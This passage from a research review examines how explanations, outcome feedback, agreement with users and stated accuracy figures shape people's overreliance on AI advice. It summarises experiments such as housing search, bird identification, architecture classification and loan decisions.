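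For people whose trust was high, reasons to doubt the AI's answer worked better than reasons to believe it. In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1, participants whose trust was above 8 accepted 56% of its wrong answers when they saw no explanation. In a second group, participants with trust above 8 saw an argument for the other answer if the model had produced one, and they accepted 42%. Each group had only 30 people. The tendency of explanations to increase acceptance applies to those that support the AI's answer, which most experiments on overreliance have used.

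The same researchers also tried to predict people's trust from what had happened so far. The AI's accuracy over the last five problems correlated with reported trust at only 0.35, and the best of five methods reached 0.51. People who have seen similar track records evidently trust the AI to quite different degrees, so an average change in reliance may not describe most of them well.

Reliance can also hold steady over a series of cases when the advice is uneven in quality. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated the jail sentences in 20 criminal cases with the help of an AI that was either accurate or inaccurate. Some saw explanations that resembled a person's reasoning, and others saw more abstract ones. Trust was higher with the accurate AI and grew over the series, while reliance did not decline. Human-like explanations raised trust only when the AI was accurate.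 In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had people estimate each sentence before and after seeing the advice, and again found that reliance did not decline over the 20 cases.

Neither paper's abstract mentions feedback. Even if participants did learn the real sentences, the experiments could not measure how much explanations increased acceptance, because everyone saw an explanation. The result for human-like explanations still fits an idea from the chatbot experiments, that a good record and convincing reasons strengthen each other. But that result concerns how much people said they trusted the AI, not how often they followed it when it was wrong.

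### From one day to the next

An early experience with an AI can still affect reliance two days later. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, had 201 people search for housing in three sessions over a week. Participants did two searches per session, such as for a shared room in Delft for 300 euros a month. Only one of the 12 houses on the website met all the requirements. Participants could look through the houses themselves or ask an AI for a suggestion. Within a session, the AI's suggestions were either all right or all wrong, and each of the eight groups had a different sequence of right and wrong sessions.

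The AI gave no explanations, so the experiment cannot measure a boost from them. The procedure also includes no message telling participants whether they had picked the right house. They got that feedback only if they opened the suggested house and compared its details with the list of requirements.

Good advice in the first session led to much more overreliance in the second. The table shows how many people asked for a suggestion that turned out to be wrong, and what share of them submitted it. The figures combine the rates that Tolmeijer and colleagues report for different groups and searches.

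| Earlier sessions | Session | Submitted the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Second | 8% |
| Right | Second | 36% |
| Wrong, then wrong | Third | 13% |
| Right, then wrong | Third | 14% |
| Wrong, then right | Third | 6% |
| Right, then right | Third | 11% |

By the third session, the AI's record no longer seemed to matter. People who had received good advice twice submitted a wrong suggestion only 11% of the time, although their trust had been rising. They may have become better at checking, which would mean they had learned about the task rather than the AI. Participants found the right house in 92% of searches in the third session, up from 66% in the second and 78% in the first. But each figure for the third session comes from fewer than 40 suggestions, and participants chose whether to ask for one, so the most distrustful people were often not counted. In the group that always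 got wrong advice, the share who asked fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last.

Tolmeijer and colleagues emphasize first impressions. People who got good advice only in the first session reported more trust, averaged over the week, than people who got it only in the last (p = .013). But such an average favors early good experiences even if people give them no special weight, because an early experience can affect more of the ratings being averaged. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and moves halfway toward 1 after a session of good advice and halfway toward 0 after a session of bad advice. If the good session comes first, trust goes to 0.75, 0.38 and 0.19, averaging 0.44. If it comes last, trust goes to 0.25, 0.13 and 0.56, averaging 0.31.

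When the AI was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust recovered and kept rising from the second session to the third. Average trust did not differ significantly among the three groups in which the AI was wrong for one session, whether that was the first, second or third.

The longest of these experiments, in Patricia Kahr's December 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, ran for two weeks. People planned deliveries with an AI over four sessions while its performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, some early experiences anchored people's behavior and led to temporary overreliance or underreliance. People also grew more tolerant of an AI's errors as they became familiar with it, and the dissertation notes that this can let trust recover when it shouldn't. Such tolerance is reasonable after a long good record, as in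 the Bayesian model, but less so after the AI's performance drops, because its old successes are then a poor guide to what it will do next.

The delivery study varied the AI's performance, how the researchers presented the AI, and how uncertain the task was, but not whether people saw explanations. Zhang and colleagues compared explained with unexplained advice across separate sessions, but didn't tell people the answers. No published experiment lasting days or weeks appears to have both varied explanations and shown people the outcomes, so nobody yet knows whether explanations still increase acceptance after people have watched an AI succeed and fail over more than one session.

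## Whether users learn to tell helpful explanations from misleading ones

Srinivasan and Thomason suspected that some of their participants distrusted all of the AI's explanations. Users who do this lose the benefit of the helpful ones. Learning which explanations to distrust would be more useful, and whether users can learn this from seeing outcomes depends partly on what is wrong with the explanation.

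### Which faults an outcome can expose

| Fault | Example from the used-car task | What the outcome shows |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing reasons for wrong advice | The AI calls a fair price too high and cites the car's mileage | The advice was wrong, so the reasons deserve a second look |
| Wrong reasons for right advice | The AI correctly calls a price too high, but says the car has no air conditioning when it does | The advice was right, which makes the reasons look better than they were |
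| Reasons that misreport how the AI decided | The AI cites the mileage, but its verdict came from a dealer's logo in the photograph | Whether the verdict was right, but not where it came from |

When an AI gives convincing reasons for wrong advice, users can learn from outcome feedback that the advice was wrong, but they still have to work out whether anything in the explanation could have revealed the error. For example, an AI may cite high mileage, which is a good reason to doubt a used car's price, but give it too much weight. A buyer who then ignores all reasons about mileage will judge the next car's price less accurately.

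Wrong reasons are harder to catch when the advice is right, because a user who judges reasons by results will credit them for the good outcome. Such cases could be common because, as with the warning sign in the earlier example, an AI that is usually right can make most of its factual errors while giving right advice. The harm comes later, when the user applies the false reason to a car without the AI's help, and only feedback on that decision could expose the error.

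Seeing outcomes also does little to show users whether an explanation reports the AI's reasoning accurately. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, use the term "bogus explanations" for those that sound plausible but don't reflect what the AI did. Users can check an explanation better against the AI's other decisions, even without knowing whether those decisions are right. If the AI supposedly judges cars by mileage, a user can predict its verdict on the next car from the mileage and see whether the prediction holds. Researchers call this *forward simulation* and use it to measure how well people understand an AI.

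Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that an explanation can accurately describe the AI's reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong for the task. If the AI had cited the dealer's logo, it would have reported its reasoning accurately, and the buyer would have had good reason to ignore its verdict.

### Learning to use explanations from feedback

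Baer and colleagues tested how well people learn to predict an AI's decisions from explanations of different quality. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A curve belonged to Class A if it contained a particular peak and to Class B if it contained a particular valley, but random peaks and valleys of similar size made these hard to find. A colored overlay showed which part of the curve the AI's decision was based on, but not what to look for there, so participants had to work out the rule themselves.

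For one group, the highlight was in the right place. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it left or right at random, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the relevant part of the curve. On 20 training trials, participants predicted the AI's classification and then saw what it was. They then made 20 more predictions without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Highlight in the right place | Average accuracy on the test | Described the AI's rule correctly |
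|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

During training, only the group with fully correct explanations rose reliably above chance, which it did by the seventh trial. The 85% group probably learned something too. The training figures are running averages, so early guesses lower them throughout. For example, someone who guesses for ten trials and then gets 70% right finishes training at 60%. A rough calculation from the published results puts this group's test accuracy between 57.5% and 67.5%, clearly above chance. The other two groups clearly did worse than the group with fully correct explanations, but Baer and colleagues could not establish whether the 85% group did.

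Even perfect explanations helped only some people learn to predict the AI. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test right, while many others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Poorer explanations thus reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

Participants learned from feedback when their prediction was wrong, but not why. They might have misread the curve, had the wrong rule, or looked in the wrong place because of a misplaced highlight. Many seem not to have realized how little they had learned. In the 55% group, which did barely better than guessing, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with fully correct explanations. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their test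 accuracy only in the fully correct group, and that correlation was weak to moderate.

The experiment measured understanding rather than reliance, because participants received no advice that they could accept or reject. The feedback showed the AI's decision rather than the correct answer, but the two never differed because the simulated AI was always right. Each participant saw explanations of only one quality, so they had no chance to learn to tell good ones from bad. Because every group saw explanations, it is unclear whether misplaced highlights gave people too little information or drew their attention to the wrong place.

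Still, this test was in some ways easy, because the AI followed one simple rule without exception and participants got clear feedback every time. Even so, only about half of those with perfect explanations learned to predict the AI well. An earlier experiment by Colin and colleagues, which Baer and colleagues review, also let people study an AI's answers alongside highlighted images before predicting new ones. People did not clearly predict better with more accurate highlights, and on some sets of images they did worse.

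The test was also hard because Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that nobody could use prior knowledge. By contrast, a buyer who reads that a car has no air conditioning can check this against the equipment list.

### Wrong explanations that readers could check

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied people who could check explanations against what they knew. They asked 136 people with varying knowledge of birds to identify 12 species from photographs. All participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own. The procedure included no feedback on answers.

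About half of the participants read a one-sentence description of the bird, and the rest saw the three photographs that the system rated most similar. The AI was right on six birds and wrong on six, and half of the explanations in each group of six were faulty. A faulty description contained a factual error, such as saying that a brown cuckoo had a black wing. A faulty set of photographs included at least two birds that were not the species the AI had named. The researchers picked these faults from the system's real output.

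When the AI contradicted experts who had identified a bird correctly, they gave up their answer 71% of the time if the photographs all showed the species the AI had named, and 43% of the time if they didn't. Some of this difference may have arisen because photographs that didn't match the AI's answer sometimes showed the correct bird. For one Tennessee warbler, the AI wrongly answered "orange-crowned warbler" but showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers. Morrison and colleagues counted that as a faulty explanation because it didn't match the AI's answer, but the photographs would have reassured anyone who had recognized the bird. By their count, the photographs failed to match the actual bird in only 40% of the cases where both advice and explanation were wrong.

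Participants with less knowledge identified only about 6% to 8% of the birds without the AI, so they had few correct answers to lose by following it. When the photographs matched the AI's answer, they identified 49% of the birds correctly, almost exactly what they would have got by always following the AI. When the photographs conflicted with it, they got 37%, because they noticed that something was wrong with the explanation and rejected some correct advice.

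Their suspicion was reasonable, but in this experiment a faulty explanation didn't indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had paired faults equally with right and wrong advice. Outcome feedback might have taught these participants to pay less attention to the photographs, and they would have done better. Outcomes therefore sometimes give users good reason to follow the AI's advice even when its explanation is bad.

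Faults in the written descriptions mattered much less than clashing photographs, for both experts and non-experts. Whether a description began with words like "definitely" or "might be" made no detectable difference to reliance. Readers can easily see a clash between photographs, but to spot a fault in a description they have to know or look for details such as the color of a cuckoo's wing.

More recent experiments with written arguments also suggest that untrained people are best at telling helpful arguments from misleading ones when they have something to check them against. In Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiments, this was an answer people already felt sure of, and in Cohen and colleagues' study it was the text of a logic question. Carro and colleagues' participants, who were judging little-known developments, did no better than guessing. None of these comparisons shows people improving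 because of outcomes, but they suggest that outcomes would help most when people can't check the argument and have only the AI's track record to go on.

### Right advice with wrong reasons

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong explanations do harm when the advice is correct. They had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then 12 in one of four groups, and finally six more alone. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's advice, one saw the advice with correct explanations, and one saw it with wrong explanations. The advice was always correct. GPT-4o wrote the wrong explanations, which cited features of the other styles, but none that participants could rule out just by looking at the photograph.

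| Accuracy | No AI | Bare advice | Correct explanations | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the 12 buildings | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Alone afterward | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Change in unaided accuracy | −2.9 points | +13.8 points | +13.7 points | +11.2 points |

Because the AI was always right, accuracy on the 12 buildings also measures how often people accepted its advice. They accepted it less often with wrong explanations than with correct ones (p = .021), so some must have noticed a problem. They could open a short guide to the three styles at any time, which made the explanations easier to check. As with the birds, people who noticed wrong explanations sometimes rejected correct advice.

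The evidence that wrong explanations harmed people's later unaided performance is weak. People who had seen wrong explanations scored about 9 points lower than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .085). Most of the gap also seems to have existed from the start, since the two groups improved by nearly the same amount. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final score gives starting scores of about 52% for the group shown wrong explanations and 59% for the group shown correct ones.

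Spitzer and colleagues put more weight on how far accuracy fell once participants lost the AI's help. After wrong explanations, it fell about 13 points more than in the group that never had an AI, compared with about 10 points more after correct ones. But it also fell about 13 points more after advice without an explanation, and people who have been following an AI that is always right start with high accuracy, so theirs has more room to fall.

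The evidence that wrong explanations affected what people believed about architecture is somewhat better. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness. People who had seen wrong explanations averaged 54.6%, significantly lower than the 62.4% average for those who had seen advice without explanations (p = .046). Their average was not significantly different from the 60.0% average for people who had seen correct explanations.

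The procedure includes no feedback on individual answers. If participants had learned the correct answer after each of the 12 buildings, they would have seen that the AI was right every time and might have believed its false reasons more readily. Feedback on the six buildings they classified alone at the end would have been more informative, because anyone who had learned a false rule would have seen it give wrong answers.

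### Learning the task well enough to catch errors

Advice without explanations improved people's later unaided accuracy about as much as correctly explained advice did. Twelve right answers about three styles work as labeled examples, and people can learn from them without reasons. But wrong answers can teach people errors in the same way. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2023 study of medical diagnosis by Vicente and Matute, in which people took on the AI's pattern of errors and became worse at the task themselves. Outcome feedback could prevent this by showing people which of the AI's answers were wrong.

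Knowing the task is the most direct protection against misleading explanations. Someone who knows that a cuckoo has no black wing doesn't have to learn from experience which kinds of explanation go with errors. Spitzer and colleagues report that Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues found in 2023 that people with little knowledge of a domain were prone to overreliance. But people often don't learn much from explanations that come with an answer.

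Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fiber or carbohydrate. Three questions depended on each nutritional fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. The first tested whether participants already knew the fact, the second came with some kind of help or feedback, and the third tested whether they had learned it. The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. The table combines three experiments with a total of 740 people.

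| On the second question, participants got | Learning score |
|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Outcome feedback with an explanation | 0.32 to 0.35 |
| The AI's recommendation with an explanation, before answering | 0.21 |
| The same, after giving a first answer | 0.12 |
| The AI's explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 |

In one experiment, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right. Gajos and Mamykina think people don't bother to consider the explanation when they already have the answer. People who saw the explanation without a recommendation had to use it to work out the answer, and they learned about twice as much. A repeat of the experiment with new participants gave the same result.

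In the first two rows, people learned little from finding out only whether they were right, even though this also revealed the correct answer because there were only two possibilities. They learned much more when the outcome came with a reason. This agrees with the older studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, in which information about the task helped more than outcomes did. The danger is that people would presumably learn a false reason just as readily if it came with a correct answer.

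No group in Gajos and Mamykina's study received explained advice and then saw the outcome, the combination that matters most for overreliance. When participants had the AI's help, they were told only that the system had recorded their response. Seeing the outcome might have led them to go back and read the explanation, especially after a mistake. But the AI never gave wrong advice, so participants had no AI errors to catch.

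Later work suggests that people can learn even when shown a recommendation if the explanation addresses the mistake they are likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed the reasons pilates suits her. In a *contrastive* explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a separate model trained on laypeople's answers.

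Participants who had the AI did five cases alone, 14 with it and five more alone, and the procedure included no feedback on answers. Those who had seen contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice of exercise with the popular one, got 47% of the final cases right after adjusting for their earlier scores, compared with 39% for ordinary explanations (p = .02) and 32% for people who never had the AI. The difference between ordinary explanations and no AI was not statistically significant. People whose explanations used a random exercise for the contrast scored 41%. Every group that had the AI also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show what people would have learned from recommendations alone.

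This AI was wrong on four of the 14 cases. To make the errors less obvious, the researchers had it recommend the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose. The contrastive explanation then compared that exercise with another wrong choice. People therefore saw ten explanations that corrected common misconceptions and four that could reinforce them, without being told which were which. They still improved on average, but outcome feedback would have let them disregard the four misleading explanations.

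A user who had learned the right lesson from Natalie's case would know to question the AI if it recommended resistance training instead of pilates to someone else who wanted to be more flexible. But people who are right 47% of the time alone should override an AI that is right 71% of the time only when they have good reason to think they know better. Seeing outcomes could help them identify those cases.

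### Discrimination from trial to trial

If outcomes teach people to tell good explanations from bad, the gap between how often they accept right and wrong advice should grow over successive trials, and it should grow more when they see explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues came fairly close to testing this by giving everyone feedback and comparing explained with unexplained predictions. They found that explanations didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but they averaged over the whole test, so they could have missed an improvement in later trials. They also had no group without feedback, so they couldn't isolate the effect of seeing outcomes.

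Li and Steyvers measured how discrimination improved with feedback, but their participants had only a confidence score to interpret. Explanations are much harder to learn from. A score of 90% looks the same on every trial, but a paragraph about a car's mileage may never be worded the same way twice, so users have to decide what misleading explanations have in common before they can count how often such explanations accompany errors.

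In both this experiment and Baer and colleagues' study of highlighted curves, some people learned well while others hardly learned at all. If people learn about explanations as unevenly, feedback could greatly reduce overreliance for some users and do almost nothing for others, even if average overreliance falls only modestly.

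## What users learn when feedback is absent, partial or late

Participants in Li and Steyvers's study learned within seconds of each choice whether the AI was right. A loan officer may wait years to find out, and someone who asks a chatbot how a helium balloon moves in a car may never find out. Such users still form opinions of an AI by comparing its answers with their own, looking for plainly wrong claims, and noticing how sure it sounds.

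### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

Psychologists first studied these habits with human advisors. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They suggest this is because people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. If they are right, adding reasons to AI advice could raise acceptance even when the reasons are poor, because users would no longer know only their own reasons. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisors quickly acquire a reputation, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

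How often an advisor agrees with you says something about how good the advisor is, provided that you are fairly good yourself. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for two parties who choose between two answers and make their errors independently:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Without feedback, users can still judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time in 54%. The more accurate advisor agrees more often, but the 20-point gap in accuracy becomes only an 8-point gap in agreement. For a user who is right only half the time, there is no gap, because agreement is 50% whatever the advisor's accuracy. Users can do better by counting only the cases they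 feel sure about. If they are right 90% of the time on those, the gap in agreement is 16 points.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people learn this way. In their experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisors, each with a face and a voice. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest heard nothing. Over 500 trials, the more accurate advisors influenced people's answers more, and feedback made no detectable difference to this effect. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizable difference, but accuracy had a significant effect on influence even among those who got no feedback on individual trials.

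This works only if the advisor's errors are independent of the user's. Suppose a buyer judges 100 used cars and gets 70 right, and most of the 30 errors come from underestimating the effect of high mileage. One AI tends to make the same mistake, and another makes different ones.

| | Shares the buyer's errors | Makes different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees on the 70 cars the buyer got right | 55 | 55 |
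| Agrees on the 30 cars the buyer got wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Agreement with the buyer | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |

A buyer who never sees the experts' verdicts will prefer the first AI, although it is less accurate than the buyer. Counting only the confident judgments doesn't help if the buyer is confident about mileage too.

These are the profiles of two of the advisors in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, scaled up to 100 cases. Another 46 people did the dot task with advisors whose accuracy and agreement the researchers varied separately. Participants without feedback rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and the advisors' accuracy made no detectable difference to their ratings. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings more than agreement did, though agreement still raised them. But feedback did not significantly change how much either accuracy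 or agreement affected the advisors' influence on people's decisions.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found the same habit in people advised by an AI model. In the study, 301 people predicted whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own, all without explanations or feedback. The first 20 cases were ones people usually feel sure about, including six that most people get wrong. One group's model made the common mistake on all six. Another group's model got those six right but made six errors on cases that most people get right. Both models were right on 14 of the 20 cases, but the first agreed with the usual human answer every time and the second only 40% of the time.

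Every group then saw identical predictions on ten more cases, of a kind people tend to be unsure about. People whose model had agreed with them more often on the early cases were more likely to switch to its answer and accepted more of its wrong predictions, so early agreement increased overreliance. A similar tendency to trust a model that agrees may explain why students without feedback followed Jones and colleagues' always-wrong chatbot as readily as the always-right one, since both had agreed with them on half of the early questions.

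A later experiment found a much weaker effect. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, analyzed 493 people's predictions of whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. An AI agreed with each person on nine, five or one of the ten hardest cases among the first 15. The level of agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the AI in the next 15 cases. However, more agreement made people who had received no feedback more confident in their own predictions.

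The two results may be compatible. Lu and Yin varied agreement with the AI on cases people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were right only 45% of the time. By the formula above, agreement on such cases provides almost no information about the AI, so people were right not to let it affect their reliance, although they mistakenly took it as a sign of their own skill.

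### Obvious mistakes and confident claims

Users can also notice some of the AI's errors without help. In a third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were in the cases where they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied less on a model that had contradicted them on cases they felt sure about if they had also agreed with it mainly on such cases, but these contradictions made no significant difference if the agreement was mainly on uncertain cases. Lu and Yin suggest that people check whether a model makes "obvious mistakes" before they give it credit for agreeing with them. This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment, because the researchers excluded about a quarter of the 402 participants to make agreement rates comparable across groups, and the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

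What people notice in familiar cases affects how they treat unfamiliar ones. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge an AI's labels for pictures, without feedback or explanations. Half saw animals, some familiar, such as a cat, and others obscure, such as a markhor. The other half saw either ordinary shapes or shapes the researchers had invented. People correctly judged whether the AI was right for about 90% of familiar animals and nearly all familiar shapes, but they did no better than guessing on unfamiliar pictures.

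Participants were more likely to accept a label for an unfamiliar picture if the AI had just been right about a familiar one. The reported odds were about 1.6 times as high for both shapes and animals. This is sensible if the AI's accuracy on familiar pictures is a guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. If it isn't, people will accept wrong labels for markhors because the AI was right about a cat, or reject correct labels because it was wrong about one.

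Explanations could reveal some errors to users who never see an outcome, because they give users more claims to check. But users who have nothing to check those claims against may go by how confident the advisor sounds. *Trust is a two way street* (2025), a paper on human advisors, reviews evidence that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy, although the two are at best weakly related. They do so even when advisors exaggerate their confidence to be more persuasive. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, an advisor who said "I'm sure" influenced people more than one who said "I think", and this difference was larger than that between accurate and inaccurate advisors. The effect may not apply to all AI advice, since words like "definitely" made no detectable difference in Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment.

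Users can also rely on a system's announcements about itself instead of evidence of its performance. In a study by Pareek and colleagues, an AI was mostly right, then mostly wrong, then mostly right again. Before the last phase, some participants read that the AI's model had been updated. They ended up trusting it about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than participants who saw no message, although the AI improved equally for both groups.

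Warnings seem to have less effect. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort abstract shapes, or tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, with advice that was right about 90% of the time at first, fell to 45%, and then recovered. The only feedback described in the procedure was during practice with the shapes. Participants accepted 86% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice. Half had read a warning beforehand to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The warned participants benefited slightly less from right advice than the others, and wrong advice harmed them about as much.

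### Practice, summary scores and stated accuracy

Designers who can't show an outcome after every decision can offer something less. The options differ in what a user could learn from them.

| What users see | What they could learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The answer after every case | How accurate the AI is, which explanations go with errors, and how to do the task | Little, if the answers are clear |
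| Answers during practice only | The same, but from only a few errors | Any later change in the AI or the cases |
| A summary score | How accurate the AI has been so far | Which recommendations were wrong |
| A stated accuracy figure | How accurate the AI was on other cases | Which recommendations are wrong, and whether the figure still holds |

People can use an AI very well when they see the correct answer every time. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified everyday objects in 256 distorted images. An AI helped with 192 of them, and darker shading showed greater confidence in an answer. The correct answer appeared after every image, with the AI's predictions still on the screen. Participants were almost as accurate as they would have been if they had always known whether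 to follow the AI or their own judgment. They improved even with an AI that was less accurate than they were.

The researchers attribute the result partly to feedback, and also to people's familiarity with the objects and having to rate their confidence in each answer. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't separate these causes. It also included no explanations beyond the shading.

Feedback on early cases can affect how much people rely on AI in later ones. Fogliato and colleagues told some participants what had happened to each defendant in the first 15 cases, and told nobody in the next 15. In those later cases, people who had received feedback relied on the AI less. Among those whose AI had mostly disagreed with them, for example, final predictions matched the AI's 66% of the time with earlier feedback and 76% without it.

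Feedback had the opposite effect in the speed-dating study by Ahn and colleagues, where it made people rely on the AI more. The AIs' accuracy may explain the difference. Ahn and colleagues' AI was right about 79% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues used two models that were each right about 66% of the time overall, but the models gave opposite answers on the study's ten hard cases. One model was therefore wrong on each of these cases, and participants probably saw an AI that was right on only about half of them. Fogliato and colleagues did not report reliance separately for right and wrong advice, so part of the fall in reliance may have come from participants rejecting correct advice.

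Only one of these experiments on limited feedback also compared explained with unexplained advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked 340 people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and, for half of the participants, also highlighted its path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

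Participants first solved some mazes alone, then practiced on ten with the AI, which was wrong on two. After each practice maze, they learned whether their own answer was right. Because each maze had four exits, this didn't always show whether the AI was right. They then did 30 test mazes without feedback, and the AI's suggestions were wrong on six. (People who got the largest mazes did half as many in each phase.) Participants never saw an accuracy figure. The researchers included the practice because people in early trials of the experiment had behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. They left out feedback during the test so that participants' opinions of the AI would stay the same.

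Explanations made no difference to overreliance on the small and medium mazes and reduced it on the largest. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort, since following a highlighted path is much less work than solving a large maze. In Cohen and colleagues' 2026 study, explanations also helped people reject wrong answers to logic questions, which fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check.

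Everyone had the same kind of practice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the feedback contributed. It may not have been needed, because a path through a wall appeared with every wrong suggestion and no right one, and anyone can see that such a path is impossible. With a weaker warning sign, like the missing mileage in the earlier example, people would learn very little from two errors. Practice may not change general trust much either. A user who starts at Beta(8, 2) and sees eight right suggestions and two wrong ones moves to Beta(16, 4), and still expects the AI to be right 80% of the time.

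Showing people an AI's overall accuracy can stop them from judging it by how often it agrees with them. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people did the same speed-dating task, but after the first 20 cases they learned that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. People relied more on the model with the higher score, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect on their reliance. Lu and Yin found similar patterns in cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so a single percentage can help people match their overall reliance to the model's accuracy but not help them tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

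Users can also learn about their own accuracy from a model's summary score. Suppose a model was right on 80% of cases and the user disagreed with it on half. With two possible answers, one side is wrong in every disagreement, and the model was wrong on only 20% of cases, so the user must have been wrong on at least 30%. Someone who disagreed with the same model on only 20% of cases cannot conclude that they made any errors. This may be why people relied on the 80% model slightly less, if anything, when it had agreed with them more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt their own ability.

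A stated accuracy figure is easy to provide because it needs no outcomes from the user's own cases, but this also makes it less reliable. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, points out that an AI's performance on one dataset can be a poor guide to its performance on different kinds of data. According to Pareek and colleagues, Yin and colleagues found that the accuracy people observed affected their trust in a model regardless of its stated accuracy.

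### Outcomes that arrive late or for only one choice

In most of the experiments with feedback, people immediately saw a clear answer to each case. In practice, outcomes often come late or not at all. Lu and Yin mention that it can take a long time to judge a model's performance in college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking. They also note that a college never finds out how a student it rejected would have done.

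Lending has both problems. Suppose that an AI advises a loan officer on 1,000 applications, with these invented results:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | 630 | 70 |
| AI recommends refusal | 120 | 180 |

The AI is right about 810 applicants, or 81%. If the officer follows every recommendation, 700 people get loans and 630 repay them, so the AI appears to be right 90% of the time. The officer eventually finds out about the 70 wrong approvals but never about the 120 wrong refusals, which are almost two thirds of the AI's errors.

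What the officer can learn depends on the decision as well as the advice.

| AI recommends | Officer | What the officer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves | Whether the AI was right |
| Approval | Refuses | Nothing |
| Refusal | Approves | Whether the AI was right |
| Refusal | Refuses | Nothing |

Overreliance can occur in the first row, where the officer accepts a wrong approval and later sees the default. It can also occur in the last row, where the officer accepts a wrong refusal. No outcome follows a refusal, so the officer can't learn of the mistake this way, however many applications they handle. They can discover a wrong refusal only by overriding it. Similarly, a doctor who accepts an AI's advice that a mole is harmless may order no biopsy, and an error would then stay hidden until the patient comes back.

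Persuasive explanations make this worse. Suppose the officer overrides 60 of the AI's 300 refusals (20%) when they come without reasons, but only 15 (5%) when they come with them. If the officer chooses which to override no better than chance, 40% of these borrowers will repay, revealing 24 wrong refusals without explanations and 6 with them. Raising acceptance of the refusals by 15 percentage points has therefore removed three quarters of the evidence that could have given the officer reason to doubt them. The officer might still learn which reasons for approval tend to go with defaults, but would learn very little about reasons for refusal.

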